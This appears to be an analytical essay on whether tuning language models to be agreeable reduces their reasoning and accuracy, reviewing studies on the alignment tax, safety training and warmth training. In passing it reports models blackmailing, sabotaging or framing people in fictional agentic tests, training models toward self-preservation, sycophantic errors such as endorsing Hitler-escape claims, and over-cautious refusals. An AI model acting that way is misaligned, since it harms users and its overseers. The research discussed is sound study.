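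In this sense, an AI system can be domesticated without being agreeable. Boudry and Friederich would apply the word to a military system whose developers keep the most lethal versions, just as some breeders select dogs for aggression. "Going feral" means that AI systems copy themselves without human supervision, not that they regain a lost skill.

Other writers apply the comparison to the training of a single model. In 2025 the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger compared a raw language model to a wild animal and the later stages of training to domestication, which in his view makes the model "livable" but not smarter. The blogger daveshap, in *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence*, calls base models wolves and answers the objection that domestication reduces ability by arguing that ability always depends on the setting. No wolf pack can manage sheep as a border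 collie does, daveshap argues, and dogs are better than wolves at everything people need, so domestication was a "strict upgrade".

This argument has some support, since domestic guinea pigs learned a water maze faster than wild cavies. But if ability means whatever users select for, then by definition selection can never reduce it, and there is nothing left to test. Users may also need things they don't select for, such as being told that their plan has a mistake. And daveshap's claim that wolves cannot come close to dogs at reading people is too strong, since wolves used people's cues to find hidden food about as well as dogs did.

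It is also unclear what counts as the wild animal in this comparison. For daveshap it is the base model, but Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that AI has been under total domestication for its whole history. Boudry seems to have the better case. A wolf has to find its own food, but a base model has never had to survive on its own. Its developers chose its data and trained it to predict text that people wrote, including text by flatterers. There is little reason to expect it to have a wolf's persistence or independence even before preference tuning.

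The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison is falsely reassuring. According to Boudry, they argue that breeders selected animals for superficial traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals. They argue that developers select AI for growing cognitive capacity, which could close the cognitive gap that makes control possible. Boudry answers that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

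That dispute is about control, but it also matters for the question of lost abilities. If developers select for capacity, they work against the decline that the animal comparison would lead us to expect. But the contrast with breeding is less sharp than Müller and colleagues suggest, because Belyaev selected foxes for tameness, which directly affects whether people can control an animal.

### The argument in steps

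To get from domestication to a loss of ability in language models, one has to accept four claims:

1. Developers select for agreeableness.
2. Selecting for one trait changes others.
3. Human support removes the need for some skills.
4. Those skills then decline.

### Selection for agreeableness

Developers select for agreeableness, though rarely for that alone. Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed for obedient, helpful and cooperative systems, and that this pressure has made some of them "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". In an article for Human Progress, Boudry mentions consumers complaining that some models had become so cautious they were boring. According to Wladawsky-Berger, OpenAI hired many people to steer ChatGPT towards friendlier answers and away from accurate but cold ones.

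According to the same account, developers don't want a chatbot that never pushes back. In daveshap's view, the market selects for four traits: usefulness (which matters most), speed, value for money and a model that "wants to be used". daveshap adds that users reject blanket sycophancy.

Developers can also select directly against sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. In training runs of about half an hour on one chip, the best methods significantly reduced the behaviours they targeted while largely preserving general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results show that developers have a good deal of choice about how agreeable a model becomes, though making it more agreeable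 may still have drawbacks.

### Whether changing one trait changes others

In animals, two traits can change together because the same genes affect both, or because the genes lie close together on a chromosome. In a neural network, the link is the weights that tasks share. For a very small training step on one task, the effect on another is roughly

change in the other task's loss ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

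Loss measures error. The step size is η (eta). The gradient g₁ lists how quickly the preference-tuning loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and g₂ does the same for the other task's loss. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose the gradients of the preference-tuning loss and another task's loss both have length 1, and the learning rate η is 0.01. One step lowers the preference-tuning loss by about 0.01. If the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees, the other task's loss also falls, by about 0.005. At 90 degrees it stays about the same, and at 120 degrees it rises by about 0.005. Shared weights therefore make side effects likely, but they can be improvements. The angle also changes during training, so only an experiment can show the total effect.

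Breeding is less precise than preference tuning. A breeder who selects animals for one trait also gets the other genes they carry. A small breeding population can also lose useful gene variants by chance. Preference tuning has no counterpart to this loss, because gradient updates directly adjust the weights of a single network.

The best evidence that the effects of alignment training can spread widely comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. After this training it misbehaved about 1% of the time, even though the training involved only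 conversation and the test required the model to act for itself using software tools.

Training on situations much closer to the test worked less well. About 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Reaching 1% took 28 times as much of this material as of the advice conversations. Training on test-like situations also didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

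The same research also includes cases where training failed to generalize. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved largely because nearly all of its training in good conduct was ordinary chat. That had been enough for chatbots, but it didn't carry over to work with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, warns more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

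These findings are compatible if how widely training affects a model depends on what the training teaches. Explanations and descriptions of character seem to generalise further than examples of correct behaviour. Preference tuning usually gives the model no reasons, only a score or a choice between two answers, so I expect rewards for pleasant chat to affect a model's manner in chat more than its mathematics.

 

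That is still only a guess about ability, because Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's earlier training also matters. Two models given identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave.

Some losses come from the training text and have little to do with the trait being trained. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animal welfare or for its own preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote the original example answers, and then either GPT-4.1 or the small model rewrote them. The small model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, fell less when it trained on its own rewrites. GPT-4.1's rewrites also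 instilled the traits more strongly, which may explain part of the extra loss. But the effect remained with a more capable teacher, which suggests that unfamiliar text causes some of the loss.

Developers may be able to avoid some of the alignment tax by choosing their data more carefully. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the tax as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Filtering the preference data reduced forgetting across a range of abilities and preserved the gains in alignment. Breeders have no equally easy way to breed for tameness without its side effects.

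### What replaces the need for a skill

In preference tuning, the closest equivalent to a farmer who feeds and protects animals is a rater who accepts a pleasant answer in place of a correct one. Suppose a user shares a business plan with an arithmetic mistake. If raters reward praise, the model scores well whether or not it checks the sums, so training does not reinforce checking them.

Agreeableness can make up for a wrong answer only where people can't or don't check it. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program that fails its tests gets no reward for being presented agreeably, and a customer who runs broken code will soon notice. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that don't do what people want to die out. That is probably true of systems that write broken code, but less so of those that give flattering advice,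 because its faults may take years to show.

Developers train models for mathematics, coding and other skills as well as agreeableness. Breeders sometimes do the same, since a shepherd wants a dog that is both obedient and good with sheep. The effect on a skill depends on whether breeders or developers keep testing for it. For current language models, candid criticism and judgement on disputed questions are more likely to go untested than algebra.

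### Whether unneeded skills decline

The comparison with domestication is the weakest step in the argument. In animals, disuse can lead to decline because harmful mutations build up in genes that no longer affect survival, or because animals that spend less energy on an unneeded organ may leave more offspring. Neither mechanism applies directly to a language model.

Training doesn't add random mutations. If preference tuning doesn't use a skill, the weights behind that skill change mainly when training on some other task alters them. The closest thing to decay through disuse is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink an otherwise untouched weight by only about 0.1%. A model is therefore much more likely to lose a skill because training overwrites it than because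 the skill goes unused.

A model doesn't save energy by losing a skill either. A network with 7 billion parameters still has 7 billion after preference tuning and needs the same computation per token, so there is no equivalent of a smaller brain. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the technologist Alberto Romero, who observes that evolution had to keep the human brain to about 20 watts, while AI systems can use gigawatts as long as they satisfy shareholders. Companies do care about running costs, but they can cut them by training smaller models or making answers shorter. Any ability lost that way would result from cutting costs, not from tuning for agreeableness.

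Preference tuning also differs from domestication in that the ancestor can be preserved. The aurochs, the ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the base model. Researchers with access to that copy don't have to guess which living relative most resembles the ancestor, a problem that weakens many of the animal comparisons. The developer can also tune the base model again, so an ability lost in one tuned model is not necessarily lost for good.

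Even in animals, domestication may leave some earlier traits in place. Boudry notes in Human Progress that dogs still bite and disobey after thousands of years of breeding. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude similarly falls back on expectations from pretraining in situations that its safety training didn't cover. If tuning leaves that much of the earlier model in place, many abilities that seem lost could just be suppressed.

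### Four predictions

The comparison is loose, but it leads to predictions that experiments can check.

If agreeableness is tied to other traits as tameness may be in animals, tuning for it should cause losses across unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, translation and spatial puzzles. A lower score after tuning alone wouldn't confirm this, since any further training can cause forgetting. The fairest control would be a copy of the same model tuned equally heavily for a different manner, such as bluntness.

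Losses should also be concentrated in tasks where a model can please people instead of using the skill. A model might become worse at judging a user's essay, or at answering a question after the user has given an opinion, but still do the same task well when nobody has a stake in the answer. This pattern would support the comparison less than a broad decline would, because rewarding flattery would produce it even if agreeableness had no side effects on other abilities.

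If the comparison holds, stronger preference tuning should cause larger losses in reasoning, much as docile dairy cattle have smaller brains than fighting cattle. Researchers can vary the strength by training copies of one model for longer or with a smaller β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the whole loss appeared during instruction tuning and did not grow with stronger preference tuning, agreeableness would be an unlikely cause.

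Finally, if the comparison holds, abilities should recover when the pressure to please ends. The evidence from animals is mixed, since feral mink regained most of their relative brain size but most other feral populations haven't. A model's weights don't change after training stops, so its abilities could recover only through a prompt that leaves nobody to please or through new training that rewards only correct answers. New training is closer to what happened to the mink, because life in the wild exposed them to new selection.

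## Reasoning and unaided problem solving after tuning

If tuning a model to please people weakened its reasoning in general, the tuned model should do worse than its base model even on exams and word problems, which involve no user to please. Researchers began testing this in 2022, and the early results were mixed.

### The first measurements

Ouyang and colleagues found large drops in InstructGPT's scores on some tests. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter model with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 contains questions about a paragraph, including some that the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP requires counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. In RTE, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a short text, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of a description.

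| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Most of the fall on SQuADv2 and all of the fall on DROP occurred during reinforcement learning. These shares are approximate because reinforcement learning started from a slightly different instruction-tuned copy. The RTE score rose by almost 10 points, so reasoning did not decline on every test.

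Part of the loss may come from how the model phrases its answers. SQuADv2 and DROP use a score called F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the right answer is two words long and the model puts those words in a polite ten-word sentence, its F1 score is 0.33 instead of 1, even though it found the answer. The worked examples show the model how short its answers should be, so phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

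On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, and instruction tuning alone lowered the score to 15.8. The version of InstructGPT with pretraining text mixed in scored 15.2 without examples but 33.3 with them, only 2 points below GPT-3 with examples. Most of the ability it seemed to have lost had only been suppressed, and came back once the prompt showed what kind of answer to give.

Mixing in pretraining text restored test scores better than a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, to 2, a hundred times its default value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which came from customers, so it doesn't directly protect reading comprehension. Pretraining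 text covers a wider range of skills. Raters liked the answers about as much with the mix as without it, so most of the loss in test scores was avoidable.

Longer training did some harm even with the mix. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

Anthropic reported better results a month after OpenAI. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tuned models of various sizes to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. Small models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense fell sharply. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no examples and stayed the same when it had some.

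This suggests that tuning made the large models' abilities easier to use without adding to them. The same may be true of programming. Models already trained on code became better at writing Python after RLHF on ordinary conversation, presumably because they followed instructions better. Bai and colleagues suspect that large models are safer to tune because they forget less when learning something new, and they warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions.

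Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model and still lost ability. The tests also differed. InstructGPT lost the most ability on tasks where the model writes out an answer or a translation, while in most of Anthropic's tests the model chooses between given options. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to answer trivia questions without being given options.

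The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the LSAT to sommelier tests. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Both versions received worked examples and wrote an explanation before choosing an answer, which made the comparison fair to the base model.

Scores on individual exams rose or fell by up to about 13 points. AP Chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%. Much of this is probably noise, because the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition with 25 questions, the rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers. Mathematics scores show no clear direction. Calculus fell by 9 points and SAT mathematics by 5, but GRE quantitative rose by 10.

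These results make a large general loss of ability in GPT-4 unlikely, at least on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers because its method of collecting them probably favoured the version that could follow instructions. Each model answered each question only once, so the exams could not show whether the tuned model's answers had become less varied.

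### Base models ahead on school mathematics

The most striking recent result in favour of base models comes from the Abu Dhabi company M42. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight base models and the tuned version of each, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's 20 attempts was right (pass@20).

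One test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 primary-school word problems. Seven of the eight base models did better than their tuned versions when the prompt contained no examples, and the gap was often around 30 points. These are five of the pairs:

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
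| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |

With eight examples in the prompt, no base model was more than 4 points ahead. The tuned models could evidently solve the problems, so at most, tuning suppressed this ability.

Even the gap without examples is hard to take as a measure of reasoning. The tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85%, while the one with 14 billion scored 67%. Tuned Kimi K2 solved 94% of the problems in Math-500, a much harder test, but only 68% of these primary-school problems. Something other than mathematical ability must have lowered the scores, possibly the answer format. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer as structured data, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers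 from free text.

The two groups also made their 20 attempts in different ways. For tuned models, Munjal and colleagues drew ordinary random samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and 0.05 leaves very little randomness. It raises each token's probability to the 20th power and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one token has a probability of 60% and another 40%, the second is chosen about once in 3,300 tries. A tuned model's 20 attempts were therefore often nearly identical.

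For base models, the researchers started one answer with each of the 20 most likely first tokens, then always chose the most likely continuation. This guarantees 20 different openings, which can greatly raise pass@20 scores. A model with a one in ten chance of being right on each independent attempt will solve 88% of problems within 20 tries, while a model that keeps giving the same answer gains nothing from the extra tries.

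Munjal and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They wanted to know whether base models could keep up if given a stronger sampling method, and they left a comparison with identical sampling to later work. Their question is reasonable, but the answer doesn't show what tuning does to reasoning. They also point out that they can't determine from their study which part of the tuning caused a difference.

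On Math-500, the result depended on which program graded the answers. The base version of Qwen3 8B scored 12.4 points higher than the tuned version with one grader, but the two were level with another. Both graders misjudged answers because of notation. One marked a correct fraction wrong because the model had used a different typesetting command for it. The choice of grader mattered less for the smallest Llama model, whose tuned version scored at least 30 points higher than its base version with either grader.

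The tuned models did much worse on versions of the Math-500 problems altered so that memorised solution methods would fail. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models reason less robustly than their scores suggest. But they report scores on the altered problems only for tuned models, so the base models may have dropped just as far.

The last test, MedCalc, consists of about 1,000 medical calculations, such as working out a patient's risk score from a description of the case. Six of the eight base models outscored their tuned versions overall. A worked example removed the gap in GSM8K but not in MedCalc, where the base version of Kimi K2 scored 89% with one example and the tuned version 75%. MedCalc is the study's best evidence for base models, but its results contain what look like copying errors. The rows for the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3B, which come from different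 developers, are identical to two decimal places in six of seven categories. The two largest gaps in the main MedCalc table depend on these rows. The base Qwen3 0.6B with one example also has the same score in every category as the base Qwen3 8B without examples.

Luck may explain some of the remaining gap. The smallest base model got 93% of the diagnosis questions right but only 5% of the questions about dates. Many medical scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can easily include the right one by chance, while an exact date is much harder to guess. All eight base models beat their tuned versions on diagnosis and risk, but three of the tuned models were ahead on laboratory values, where guessing should help less.

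*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites these results to support the claim that base models outperform aligned ones on reasoning benchmarks. The results support only the narrower claim that large base models can solve most school-level problems if they get many varied tries, and that their tuned versions can too if the prompt makes clear what to do.

A comparison on a different subject slightly favoured tuning. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models on how common things are in the US population, such as diabetes among people of a given age and income. They scored five base models and their tuned versions on 94 such tasks. In all five pairs, the tuned version matched or beat the base model. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks, and lowered it on a few, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma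 models.

This counts against the idea that base models are better at everything, but it provides little evidence about reasoning. The benchmark tests knowledge of statistics, and the models had little of it. In the main ranking for these tasks, the best average was 33 out of 100. The scale also stops at zero, the score for uninformed guessing. If a base model scored zero on a task and tuning made its estimates worse, the score would not change.

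### Preference tuning on its own

Munjal and Plečko compared base models with finished assistants, which had gone through several kinds of training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) instead compared a model just before and after preference tuning. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which Yuan had already instruction-tuned to work with the reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. Yuan then used a form of DPO to train it on 549 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the training eight times with different random seeds.

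| Task | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a text | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 |
| Write a structured request to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 |

Yuan decided in advance to call an ability preserved only if the data could rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction. This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen because a study is too small to detect one. Extraction met the standard. Tool requests narrowly missed it, because the data could not rule out a loss of slightly more than 5 points. Performance on the sorting task got much worse in all eight runs.

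The training pairs may explain this. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words and the rejected one was a shorter version without figures and dates. The sorting task requires only a single label, which is almost the opposite of the preferred style. Yuan suggests that the losses grow as tasks differ more from that style, but points out that three tasks are too few to establish this. Extraction may also have had an advantage, because at least half of its test items involved the same company and section as a training pair.

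The model became worse at the sorting itself, as well as too wordy to give a label. By the end of training, 11% of its answers were labels it had made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and another 26% were valid labels for the wrong category. Made-up labels peaked at 20% partway through training and then became less common, while wrong-category answers kept increasing.

More than 96% of DPO's effect on the relative likelihood of preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. They became hundreds of times less likely per token, or about a million times with the reduced numerical precision that Yuan used for training. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before. Yuan doesn't attribute the damage to this suppression, because the training also included a term that kept reinforcing the long preferred answers. A run without that term would help separate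 the two possible causes.

Yuan's most useful lesson for other studies is that exact-match scoring can make a change in answer format look like a serious loss of ability. Partway through training, measured accuracy on the extraction task fell to 62% because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

Yuan's experiment shows that preference tuning can badly damage performance on one task while hardly affecting another in the same field. But the training rewarded length and detail, not agreeableness, and it adjusted only 0.034% of a small model's weights. The preference pairs were also artificial and easy to tell apart. Human preferences are messier, and it isn't clear whether that makes the side effects smaller or larger.

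### Safety training and reasoning models

Some of the largest measured losses in reasoning come from safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science, compared with 40.8% for the ordinary assistant its developers started from. But it also gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions, up from 17%.

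The researchers then trained the model for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two versions of the refusals. In the first, the same short piece of thinking came before every refusal. After this training, the model gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time, but its average on the reasoning tests fell to 32.5%, lower than before it learned to reason at length. In the second, a long chain of thought came before each refusal. The average fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time.

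The size of the loss also depended on the model. Huang and colleagues trained models on long chains of thought from a DeepSeek model. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, fell by only 1 point for a model that had already learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, but by 7 points for s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar text does less damage, which fits the earlier result that Qwen3.5-4B lost less on the same test when it trained on its own rewrites.

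These losses should not be attributed to agreeableness, because refusing a request is the opposite of being agreeable. Training a model to be more agreeable could even make it refuse less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes preference alignment, which might concern a model's tone, from safety alignment, which concerns refusals and resistance to misuse. Huang and colleagues also trained the model to copy example answers, as in instruction tuning, without using any preferences.

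The damage may have come from the short, repetitive thinking in the training examples rather than from the refusals. A model that sees the same few lines of thinking a thousand times may learn to think briefly, which works poorly for competition mathematics. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short thinking would test this. Length may not be the whole explanation, though. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so the repetition may have done more harm than the brevity.

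Researchers are trying to reduce the loss of reasoning ability. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses rewards that a program can check and picks training examples of moderate difficulty.

### How a tax can be negative

In the geometric theory proposed by Young, a tax can also be negative, which means that training for safety improves some other ability. The theory treats training as a move of limited length through the model's internal space, where safety and a capability are two directions. The greatest safety gain that a move can achieve for a given change in capability is

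safety gain = capability change × cos α + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

where α is the angle between the two directions and B is the longest move that training allows.

If B is 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, the two directions partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of about 0.87. A developer who insists on no change in capability can then gain at most 0.87 in safety. Getting the full gain of 1 means accepting a capability loss of 0.5, all of it for the last 0.13 of safety.

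At 60 degrees the cosine is +0.5, and the same full safety gain raises capability by 0.5. The tax is negative, so a developer who cared only about safety would also get a more capable model. If the developer wants a capability gain of only 0.2, the formula gives a safety gain of 0.95, more than the 0.87 available when capability stays fixed.

Young's tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, because squaring the cosine removes the minus sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a capability are connected, but not whether the connection helps or hurts. According to the formula, the rate is 1 when the directions coincide, so that safety and capability rise together, and also when they are exactly opposed. Young's statement that any safety gain at a rate of 1 requires a loss of capability is true only when they are opposed.

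Young's theory is about safety, but the same geometry could apply to agreeableness. Learning to please people might help a model work out what a vague request means, which would put the angle below 90 degrees. It might have almost no effect on algebra. It could well make the model worse at finding flaws in a user's essay, which would put the angle above 90 degrees. If so, it makes little sense to measure the effect of agreeableness with a single number, since it would improve some abilities and weaken others.

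Young also explains why the tax might be lower in large models. A model stores many more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles. If the directions of unrelated abilities are random, each ability adds an average of 1/d to the tax rate, where d is the number of dimensions. A hundred such abilities would add 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions but 0.01 in a model with 10,000. The part of the tax that comes from a real conflict between safety and an ability would remain at any model size.

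This fits Anthropic's finding that small models lost ability and large ones didn't, but the simpler idea that large models forget less fits it too. Young suggests measuring how much ability models of different sizes lose on each task. If the loss shrinks towards zero as models grow, the overlap was accidental, but if it levels off above zero, developers face a real trade-off and would have to change what they train for. Young has proved theorems about an idealised model but has not run this test.

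There is some evidence that tuning can improve test scores. InstructGPT improved on RTE, and Anthropic's larger models improved on most tests when given no examples. But a model may score higher because it better understands what the question asks, even if it reasons no better. This seems likely for Anthropic's models, since their advantage disappeared when the base models were given examples.

### Longer and more open work

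Tuned models often score far higher than base models on open-ended questions, but these comparisons are even harder to interpret than those on exams and word problems, which have short answers. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on literary and linguistic analysis, and the two base models came last. On the 222 questions shared by all the models, human graders gave DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7% and the tuned DeepSeek V3 40.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the scores were 7.9% and 34.6%.

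DeepSeek V3 Base probably contains nearly as much knowledge of literature as the tuned model, which gained most of its knowledge in the same pretraining. But the base model doesn't reliably answer a question and then stop. The prompts and the limits on answer length also differed between base and tuned models, so it's unclear how much of the gap in scores came from tuning. Still, the scores show that an untuned model can be nearly useless for such work without careful prompting.

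Longer tasks are harder. A coding assistant working alone has to plan a change, write it, run the tests and fix its own mistakes, while keeping to the user's goal throughout. The assistants that companies release for this work are tuned, so when they succeed, they show that tuning permits a high level of unaided problem solving.

The assistants' success doesn't show that tuning leaves reasoning unharmed. Showing that would require a comparison with untuned versions of the same models, but a base model that responds to a question by adding more questions is unlikely to get through hours of work in the right format. The assistants may also owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which could more than make up for any loss from preference tuning. Results from unreleased models don't help settle the question unless their developers explain how they trained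 them.

A fairer test would take two copies of a model that can already use software tools, reward only one for pleasing people, and then give both the same long tasks. Researchers would also need to score the finished work on whether it does the job, not on the copy's manner.

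## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained to be warm

The most direct test of whether sounding warmer reduces a model's accuracy comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chatbots to sound warmer, then gave the originals and the warm copies the same questions. The warm copies made more mistakes, although most did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

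### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues call a reply warm if it leads users to infer good intentions and friendliness. They sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They drew equally from six kinds of request, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written it, adding empathy, reassurance and words such as "we". The researchers had instructed it to leave the facts unchanged, and they compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

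The researchers trained Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies. All five had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment compares each one with a warmer copy of itself.

The researchers measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to estimate how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". The score is the logarithm of the first likelihood divided by the second. A reply that is equally likely after either opening scores 0, and one that is twice as likely after the friendly opening scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the copies saved after the second pass. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

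The questions came from four sets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and Disinfo tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers rephrased as questions about a relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old"). They used 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

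### More wrong answers

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, according to a regression that accounts for differences between models and question sets. Errors rose by 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the set, and the average relative increase in errors was about 60%.

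One Disinfo question is whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the original model replied that Hitler died in a Berlin bunker in 1945. The warm copy called the question intriguing and wrote that declassified American documents supported the claim that he escaped.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, for example by writing "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

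When the user stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a gap of 11.0 points with a false belief and 7.6 without one, so only about 3.4 of the 11 points come from extra sensitivity to the user's opinion.

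The 2025 version also gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points each one gained or lost after warmth training. The first three columns combine the four question sets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K is the set of primary-school word problems that Munjal and colleagues also used.

| Model | Plain questions | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief | MMLU | GSM8K |
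|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.2 | −13.0 | −15.1 | −8.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.9 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −27.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −10.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.9 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

Accuracy losses varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Llama 8B hardly changed on plain questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points. When users were sad, the loss was much larger in three models but smaller in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

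### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

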